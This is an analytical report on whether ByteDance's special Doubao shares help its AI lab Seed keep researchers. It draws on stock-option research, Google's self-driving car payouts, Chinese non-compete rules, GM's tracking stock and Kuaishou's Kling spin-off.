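Research on ordinary stock options is mostly about American companies, and none of the studies below covers an AI lab. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) examined turnover at American companies that had made large option grants to ordinary employees. In the year of the grant and the next two years, when the options had not fully vested, annual departures fell by about 2% of the workforce. If a company normally loses 20% of its staff each year and half of its employees receive options, about a fifth of the recipients who would otherwise have left stayed.

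Most of the employees who stayed because of the options did not stay for long. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier reduction. A company with 1,000 employees would have 60 fewer departures over the first three years, then about 52 extra in the fourth. Some companies made further large grants, which may have hidden part of the reversal.

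Companies might make large grants when staff would have stayed anyway, so lower turnover after a grant doesn't by itself prove that the options kept people from leaving. But Aldatmaz and colleagues found lower turnover only when the stock market had performed well since the grant. This is what one would expect if employees were staying for their options, which are worth little after the market falls.

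*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) may be more relevant to Seed because it studies Chinese companies. It used records of individual employees to look for a cluster of resignations just after vesting dates. These dates were close to random, so a sudden rise in resignations was unlikely to have a cause other than vesting. Chen lists the sample as Chinese firms with American stock listings between 1999 and 2014.

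Shortly after vesting, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than expected. Only voluntary departures rose, and they rose more when the options were worth more. Gong and colleagues estimate that the options delayed departures by three to five months.

Even that can be useful to an AI lab. Seed's teams took about three months to fix the training problems that held up Doubao 2.0, and losing key engineers during those months could have delayed it further. If a company only needs a team to stay together until the model is finished, it may not mind if some members leave afterwards.

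ByteDance's quarterly vesting probably spreads such departures out. If the 40,000 shares in the example vested in sixteen equal batches, each would be worth about $43,000 at the August price. A researcher with a good offer elsewhere has less reason to wait for $43,000 than for a yearly batch worth $170,000.

Vesting seems to have a much larger effect on chief executives. An accounting change in the United States prompted 723 companies to remove vesting periods from their options, at times that depended on when their financial years ended. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* that this let CEOs keep 33% more of their options if they left, and that the rate of voluntary CEO departures rose from 5% to 21%. Seed's best-paid researchers may be more like these CEOs than like ordinary employees, since equity could be a large part of their pay and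 other companies are eager to hire them.

### Why the link to AI could help

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) helps to explain another possible advantage of tying the shares to AI. It tested three possible reasons for granting options widely: to make people work harder, to attract optimists and to retain staff. It rejected the first because a middle manager has too little influence on the share price for options to be a sensible reward for effort. The other two fitted the data.

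Oyer and Schaefer argue that options help retain staff because share prices and outside job offers tend to rise together when an industry does well. Options therefore become more valuable just when rivals are bidding for staff, and the employer doesn't have to renegotiate everyone's salary. They applied this model to option grants at 216 companies. At the median company, a middle manager with a salary of $90,000 who left a year after the grant would forfeit options worth about $71,000 if the industry had done well, and about $16,000 if it had done badly.

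A second test supported the same conclusion. Companies in industries with volatile share prices were more likely to grant options widely, but once the researchers accounted for this, the volatility of a company's own shares made no significant difference to whether it did so.

Ordinary ByteDance options fit this argument poorly, because a weak year for online shopping can cancel out the gains from an AI boom. Doubao shares should keep pace with rivals' offers better, but only if ByteDance raises their price enough. By May 2026 the price had risen far more slowly than Moonshot's valuation, so the shares had matched only a small part of the rise in what rivals could offer.

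In the evidence on attracting optimists, an employee with moderate tolerance for risk who expected the share price to rise by 25% a year would have preferred the options to cash of equal cost at 205 of the 216 companies. With more modest expectations, the same employee would often have preferred the cash. The people at Seed who choose to take a bonus or salary in Doubao shares are therefore likely to be those who already believe in the lab, and many of them would probably have stayed anyway.

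### Google's self-driving car project

Awards tied to one unit can also make people rich enough to leave. Google set up such awards for its self-driving car project in 2010, according to a 2017 Bloomberg report in The Independent. The aim, similar to ByteDance's, was to link pay to the success of the project instead of Google's advertising business. Some staff received bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries, and Google held these awards in a separate entity. After several years, Google multiplied the awards' value by a figure based on periodic valuations of the project and paid out some or all of the result.

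In late 2015 Google applied a large multiplier to staff awards. One team member's multiplier was 16, on awards built up over four years, which would turn $200,000 into $3.2 million. Two people familiar with the payments called them "F-you money". More staff left in 2016, and people familiar with the matter said the payouts had given them less financial reason to stay.

Some staff also left because they were frustrated by slow progress, wanted to start their own companies, or had doubts about the project's new leader, John Krafcik. Chris Urmson, who had led the project, left in August 2016 and was working on a start-up. Other early members founded the self-driving truck company Otto, which Uber soon bought. The payouts probably made it easier for people to act on plans they already had.

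They were also expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in early 2016 that project milestones in its newer businesses had helped raise its costs, and one person said this referred to the car team's pay. The project was still years away from a commercial driverless service. In December 2016 it became a separate company, Waymo, which replaced the scheme with a more uniform pay structure.

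ByteDance's scheme is less likely to prompt many staff to leave at once. The price of Doubao shares has risen by 70%, far less than sixteenfold, and staff receive their shares in stages. If ByteDance limits sales of Doubao shares as it does for ordinary options, staff will also receive the cash over several years. But Li has said that some Seed staff might make several hundred million yuan in four years if the business did very well. People with that much money could retire or fund their own start-up, so the scheme could become less effective at retaining them if the business succeeds.

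### Non-compete agreements

Chinese employers can also restrict where people work after they leave. Under the Labour Contract Law, senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality can agree with their employer not to join a competitor for up to two years. The employer must pay them monthly compensation during that time. A Supreme People's Court interpretation that took effect in September 2025 lets employees who never had access to confidential information ask a court to declare such a clause ineffective. Few of Seed's model researchers would qualify, because they know how the lab trains its models.

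Sixth Tone found that some companies had extended non-compete agreements beyond senior staff to recent graduates and even interns, and that employers had sued people who often could not pay the penalties. Chinese courts heard 316 non-compete cases in 2020, 93 of them involving the technology industry. These figures are old, and they leave out people who turned down a job because they feared being sued.

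A strict non-compete can be harder for a rival to overcome than unvested stock. The rival can offer to pay the penalty, but it still can't be sure the researcher will be free to work. Knowledge of how to train large models also goes out of date quickly, so a researcher who spends a year away from the field is worth less to the next employer.

American evidence suggests that companies use equity partly as a substitute for legal restrictions on leaving. When states adopted a legal doctrine that made it harder for employees to move to rivals, companies there cut their option grants, according to *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020). The cuts were largest at companies that did a lot of research and had rivals nearby. When states later rejected the doctrine, option grants rose again.

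It is unclear how strictly ByteDance enforces non-competes at Seed. Nearly 30 of its technical staff joined Tencent, a direct competitor, in about a year. That would have been difficult if ByteDance had held them all to long restrictions. It may have decided that the agreements were too slow or costly to enforce, or that strict terms would put off recruits. Either would have given it more reason to rely on equity.

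### Seed since May 2026

Gu Quanquan, who left in June, is the clearest case of a senior staff member leaving since the Financial Times article. He later criticized slow technical decisions, which suggests that pay was not his only concern.

Zhou Chang, who led Seed's work on image and video models, reportedly left to found a company in physical AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the real world. In early June his responsibilities had grown to include the lab's robotics team, according to DoNews. The reports that he had left came after Seed reorganised its large-model department in August and gave part of the vision-language research he had managed to the teams working on language models. 雷峰网 wrote in December that accounts of his move conflicted and that it could not establish a direct link to the reorganisation.

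If Zhou did leave to start a company, Doubao shares would have been a weak incentive to stay. A founder owns a large part of the new business and may give up a good deal of unvested equity for it. An employer can more easily make its staff expensive for rivals to hire than dissuade someone who hopes to start their own company.

Other researchers stayed and moved up. In August, Qin Yujia, who joined in 2024 through the Top Seed programme, took charge of post-training for office work and AI agents. According to leaks in November, Zeng Yan, who had argued for the larger video model, held a grade equivalent to senior director. 雷峰网 notes that such posts pay an estimated several million yuan a year. These promotions gave both researchers reasons to stay besides Doubao shares.

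There is less news of senior researchers joining from outside. Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek was reported in April, and most of the 100 graduates Seed set out to recruit that month are not due to finish their degrees until 2027.

Reorganisation also makes departures harder to count. In September LatePost reported that Seed's post-training team for chat was shrinking because the business needed less of its work, according to IT之家's *拿下 2 亿日活跃用户后，消息称字节跳动豆包收缩对话团队*. Some members stayed in Seed but moved to other teams, including those for reinforcement learning and office tasks.

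LatePost also reported that a neighbouring team of about 50 people, which works on the Doubao app, would lose half its members through transfers and layoffs. Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public relations, denied that these were layoffs. He said the change affected 11 people, three of whom had left ByteDance, etnet reported. Only resignations are a fair test of whether the shares retain people, so a count of departures from Seed would have to separate them from transfers and dismissals.

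### Separating the shares from other causes

The figure of about 70 departures in the year to April 2026 is an imperfect baseline for comparison, because ByteDance introduced Doubao shares in October 2025 and the scheme was running for about half of that year. The figure may also include people who had decided to leave before they knew about the shares.

Too much else changed at about the same time to tell whether Doubao shares kept researchers from leaving. ByteDance enlarged its bonus pool and shortened the vesting period for some awards, and the success of Seedance 2.0 made Seed a more attractive place to work. Tencent had filled many of the posts in its new AI departments, and its share price had fallen. Each of these could have reduced departures without Doubao shares, while the August reorganisation could have increased departures.

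Even if fewer people left the following year, that might not show whether the shares worked, because the numbers are small. If the shares reduced departures by a fifth, about the effect that Aldatmaz and colleagues found among people who received options, Seed would lose 56 people instead of 70. If people decide independently, the difference between the two yearly counts has a standard error of about √(70 + 56), or 11. Even if the shares had no effect, a gap of 14 or more would arise by chance about one time in five. Researchers often leave in groups, which makes chance differences larger.

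ByteDance's decision to expand the scheme is also ambiguous evidence. Managers might have expanded it because the shares were keeping people, or because too many were still leaving.

ByteDance could run a better test with its own records. It could check whether resignations rise just after shares vest, as Gong and colleagues did. It could also compare teams in Flow and Volcano Ark that received Doubao shares with similar teams that did not, although managers probably gave the shares first to the people they most feared losing. Comparing employees who swapped cash for shares with those who kept the cash would be less useful, because the first group was already more optimistic about Seed.

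Testing whether the shares prevent departures or only delay them will take longer, because the first grants will probably not fully vest until about October 2029. The American research suggests that resignations would rise around then, unless newer grants gave people another reason to stay.

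## What does separate stock for one unit do to the rest of ByteDance?

When the Financial Times revealed the $13 offer, it also raised an objection. According to vc.ru's summary, Seed's staff could profit from their own work without depending on the rest of ByteDance, but the scheme might split the workforce and make other departments less willing to work with the AI team. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect. ByteDance's ordinary shareholders ultimately pay for the shares, and a plan reported in November 2026 made the possible cost much larger.

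### Why Seed needs the other teams

Seed sells almost nothing itself and relies on the Doubao app, the video editor CapCut, Douyin and Volcano Engine for users, usage data and most of the revenue. In chat, for example, a Seed team adapts the lab's base model into smaller models that the Doubao app runs directly, according to LatePost reporting relayed by IT之家. A separate team on the app side worked on strategy and testing for the same conversations. If either team loses interest in helping the other, the product gets worse.

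The new shares barely change the financial incentives of people outside the scheme. A Douyin manager still holds ordinary options, whose value includes the AI business, but these always gave any one person little financial reason to help Seed. If the manager has $1 million of ByteDance stock and does something for Seed that adds $100 million to a group worth $400 billion, the manager's stock gains $250.

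Seed's own incentives change more. Suppose a researcher holds $300,000 of ordinary stock and $300,000 of Doubao shares, and ByteDance values the AI business at $28 billion. That would be the value if there were one Doubao share for every ordinary share. The researcher's team has enough spare computing time for one of two projects.

| Project | Gain to the group | Gain credited to the AI business | Researcher's gain on ordinary stock | Researcher's gain on Doubao shares |
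|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better advertising model for Douyin | $500 million | $0 | $375 | $0 |
| A new feature for Volcano Engine's customers | $200 million | $200 million | $150 | about $2,140 |

The first project would be better for the group, but the second would be worth more to the researcher. ByteDance could correct this by crediting the AI business with part of Douyin's gain. A credit of $250 million would make the advertising model worth about $3,050 to the researcher. But managers would have to agree on the credit for every such project, and Douyin's managers would have reason to argue for a low credit.

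### Pay gaps among colleagues

The main published sign of resentment is the nickname "Seed lords", which 雷峰网 describes as partly teasing and partly envious. This is weak evidence, because people can envy a team and still work well with it, and some may want to join it.

Research on pay comparisons gives more reason for concern. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez told a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about a newspaper website that listed the salaries of California's public employees. A few days later, they surveyed staff at all three campuses about their jobs, and about a fifth replied. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had heard about the site were less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. The information made no difference to people who earned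 more than the median.

Card and his colleagues measured what people said, so their results don't show whether anyone worked less. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani tested that in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018). They hired 378 workers in India for a month of manufacturing work and put them in teams of three. In some teams everyone received the same daily wage, while in others the wage depended on each person's initial productivity, with gaps of less than 5% between levels. Among people who earned the same wage, those on teams with unequal pay produced 0.45 standard deviations less than those on teams with equal pay, and their attendance was 18 percentage points lower. Unequal teams also did worse in games where cooperating would have earned them more money.

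The damage disappeared when workers could easily see that their better-paid teammates produced more. Few people at ByteDance would dispute that the Seed researchers behind Seedance 2.0 achieved something unusual. But it's harder for an engineer at Volcano Engine to judge whether a pretraining researcher deserves better equity, and harder still for one of the data workers whose grading helped make the model good.

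Neither study is a close match for ByteDance. The Indian workers had short-term, low-paid jobs, and the Californian staff compared themselves with people in the same department. A Douyin advertising manager may not think of a Seed researcher as a peer. *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2022) found that employees of a large Asian bank worked fewer hours after learning that their peers earned more than they had thought, but slightly longer hours after learning the same about their managers, whose jobs they might one day get. By this reasoning, the shares could even motivate people elsewhere in ByteDance who have a realistic chance of moving to Seed.

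Resentment is most likely in the teams closest to the lab, and ByteDance has begun to extend the shares to staff in two of them, Flow and Volcano Ark. This is a sensible partial response, but it also creates a new division within those departments, since some people who work on the Doubao models have the shares and their colleagues may not.

Reorganisations make it harder to decide who should get the special stock. ByteDance merged the Doubao and Feishu product teams in July. The August list of eligible staff included people who work on the main Doubao app but didn't mention Feishu staff, so engineers in the merged team may have different kinds of equity. In September, some members of Doubao's shrinking chat team were due to move to Feishu. ByteDance hasn't said whether people who make that move keep their unvested Doubao shares. If moving means losing those shares, they have a good reason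 to refuse a transfer that the company needs.

### The November letter and who pays

In a November 2026 letter to investors, which The Information reported first, ByteDance set out its plan for 300 million AI shares and proposed postponing the deadline for a listing or a full exit to December 2030. It also offered to buy back up to $6 billion of investors' shares at a valuation of about $400 billion. The Business Times, which carried Bloomberg's account, attributes the plan for AI staff to one person who had seen the proposal. Reuters could not independently confirm the letter, according to *Владелец TikTok ByteDance оценил компанию в $400 млрд* on the Ukrainian financial site Minfin.

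If the 300 million shares pay out their full value at the August price, they would cost $5.1 billion, or 1.3% of the group's value. ByteDance would owe this in cash, so everyone who holds ordinary equity would bear the cost, including staff in other units. Someone at TikTok with $200,000 of ByteDance stock would in effect contribute about $2,550. Spread over four years, the $5.1 billion is roughly $1.3 billion a year. That is about 3% of annual earnings at the rate of the first half of 2026, when ByteDance earned about $20 billion. Its profit was slightly lower than a year earlier, and Minfin names AI spending and the competition for staff among the causes.

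If the AI business tripled in value, the cost of the same shares would grow to $15.3 billion. Ordinary shareholders would also be much better off, since they would keep most of the gain. If AI did badly, they would owe less. The plan pays for itself if keeping researchers raises the group's value by 1.3%. That is a modest gain to expect if one believes that AI will decide ByteDance's future, but it would be hard to achieve if most of the recipients would have stayed anyway.

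At $241.35 a share, the $6 billion buyback would cover about 25 million shares, or 1.5% of the group, so ByteDance would retire slightly more ordinary equity than it promises to AI staff. Investors who sell would get about a fifth less per share than in the highest-priced recent private deals.

Postponing the deadline may matter more to investors than either amount. The extension is four years, to December 2030, so the current deadline must be December 2026. ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of the company, a stake that would be worth $240 billion at the letter's valuation. ByteDance could not buy all of it with profits of about $40 billion a year. The company is asking these investors to wait longer for a full exit while it gives AI staff a new claim on the part of the business that may grow fastest.

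### What happened at General Motors

Doubao shares resemble tracking stock, which a parent company issues to follow the results of one unit while keeping ownership of that unit. General Motors made tracking stock well known in the 1980s. In 1984 it bought Electronic Data Systems (EDS), Ross Perot's computer services company, for about $2.5 billion, and paid partly in a new Class E stock whose dividends depended on EDS's earnings. EDS's managers and programmers were used to being paid in the stock of a fast-growing company, and GM wanted to give them stock that would not rise and fall with car sales. A year later GM bought the defence and electronics company Hughes Aircraft for about $5 billion, partly in Class H stock that followed Hughes's results.

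Unlike Doubao shares, the GM shares tied to EDS and Hughes traded on the stock exchange and carried votes. But their holders owned a special class of GM stock, not EDS or Hughes themselves, and GM's board decided how the units dealt with the rest of the company.

Disputes began quickly at EDS because GM was both its owner and its largest customer. EDS took over GM's computing and thousands of GM employees, many of whom resented the move. Whenever GM's car divisions paid more for computing, EDS's earnings rose and theirs fell. Perot wanted long contracts at fixed prices, while the divisions complained of overpaying and wanted prices based on EDS's costs. The two sides also fought over whether GM could audit EDS's books and how much stock EDS's managers should get. In December 1986 GM paid about $700 million to buy out Perot and a few associates.

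Douyin is the same kind of customer for ByteDance's AI business. Suppose Douyin pays it $500 million a year for models, and ByteDance values the AI business at $28 billion, seven times its revenue of $4 billion. Raising the internal price by 20% would move $100 million a year from Douyin's accounts to the AI business. The group would earn nothing extra, but the AI valuation would rise by $700 million, or 2.5%. That would add nearly $130 million to the value of 300 million Doubao shares.

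GM eventually separated both units. In 1996 it split off EDS by exchanging each Class E share for a share in the independent company, and EDS paid GM $500 million as part of the split. Some Class E holders sued, arguing among other things that the deal had bypassed a rule in GM's charter that entitled them to ordinary GM stock worth 120% of their shares if GM disposed of EDS. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in *Solomon v. Armstrong* (1999). GM merged Hughes's defence business into Raytheon in 1997 and split off the rest, mainly satellite television, in 2003.

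ByteDance should find such disputes easier to contain because Doubao shares have no outside holders and no market price that could fall if investors dislike an internal contract. The company can decide what Douyin pays, and staff who lose out can do little except complain or leave.

### Do the shares prepare a spin-off?

GM separated from the units behind its tracking stocks after 12 and 18 years, and some Chinese commentators expect ByteDance to do the same with its AI business. In June 2026 a column in DoNews argued that Doubao shares had already completed the most important preparation for a spin-off by giving the AI business a value separate from the group's. Outside investors could use the internal price as a reference. ByteDance could then keep control while others helped pay for chips, and the spending would take less from the profits of its older businesses.

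The column's example was Kling, the video generator of Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video. The column suggested that large companies consider separating an AI business when it needs heavy, continuing investment and has begun to earn substantial sums. Kling met both conditions. In May, Kuaishou was seeking a $20 billion valuation for Kling and a 2027 listing, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI for Hong Kong IPO*. Morgan Stanley noted at the time that investors tend to pay more for companies that do only AI.

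Kuaishou has since moved ahead with separating Kling. In July it disclosed a funding round of up to $3 billion from investors including technology groups, state investment funds and entertainment companies (Jiang, 2026, *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*). The round closed on 30 October. By then Kling had picked three banks for a Hong Kong listing that could raise at least $1 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). A November column in DoNews said the filing was planned for early 2027.

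The terms show that ByteDance is still far from a similar deal. Most of the Kling figures come from ciw.news' *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round*.

| | Kling | ByteDance's AI business |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A subsidiary that is taking over Kling's models, assets and research staff within nine months | Departments of the group |
| Outside investors | 16.67% | None reported |
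| Set aside for staff | 15% of the subsidiary, about $2.7 billion | 300 million virtual shares, about $5.1 billion |
| Who set the valuation | Investors, at $18 billion including the new money | ByteDance, total not public |
| Revenue at an annual rate | About $500 million | $4 billion |

Kling's staff have equity in a separate company, at a price outsiders have paid, and a listing would let them sell it on an exchange. Senior people have still left. Li Han, who moved to Kling in late June to lead its models and algorithms, had reportedly gone by 18 November, less than three weeks after the funding closed. DoNews also reports that Kling's technical founder left in 2025 and two core developers left in August. It isn't clear how much equity any of them had or gave up.

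The separation hasn't rescued Kuaishou either. It still owns 68% of Kling and includes all of Kling's results in its own accounts. In the third quarter, Kuaishou's research spending rose 42%, its revenue fell 11%, and it made a net loss of 960 million yuan. Its shares fell to HK$20.42 the day after the results, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*. They had been at HK$52.60 on the day of the spin-off news in May. Kuaishou has roughly 4.3 billion shares, so after the results the whole company was worth about $11 billion, less than its stake in Kling at the July valuation. Stock investors seem to doubt that valuation, perhaps because brokers expected Kling's revenue to be flat in the third quarter.

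Doubao would be much harder to separate than Kling, which makes one kind of product and sells it mainly to people who work with video. Seed's models serve a chatbot, a cloud business, office software and most of ByteDance's older apps. According to DoNews's June column, investors would question Doubao's independence if it kept its free access to Douyin's users and data after a separation, but paying for that access would shrink its profit margins. ByteDance would also lose some of its power to decide which products get the best models and the scarce chips.

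ByteDance isn't opposed to spin-offs in principle. Dongchedi, its car information app, raised about $600 million from outside investors in 2024 and was reportedly considering a Hong Kong listing in February 2026. But Dongchedi is simpler to separate than Seed because it has its own customers and needs little from the rest of the group besides traffic from Douyin.

ByteDance also needs the money less than Kuaishou, whose main business is shrinking. Its actions since June point towards closer integration. It merged the Doubao and Feishu teams in July and asked investors in November for four more years before a listing or a full exit. The Chinese authorities would also have to approve any listing. A spin-off of the AI business in the next year or two therefore looks unlikely, and the need to retain researchers is enough to explain the shares.

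If ByteDance separated the business, Seed's staff would have less protection than GM's Class E holders had. GM's charter dealt with a sale of EDS, and the holders could vote on the split. Unless the Seed staff's contracts provide for conversion into real stock, ByteDance could set its own price and buy them out before a listing.
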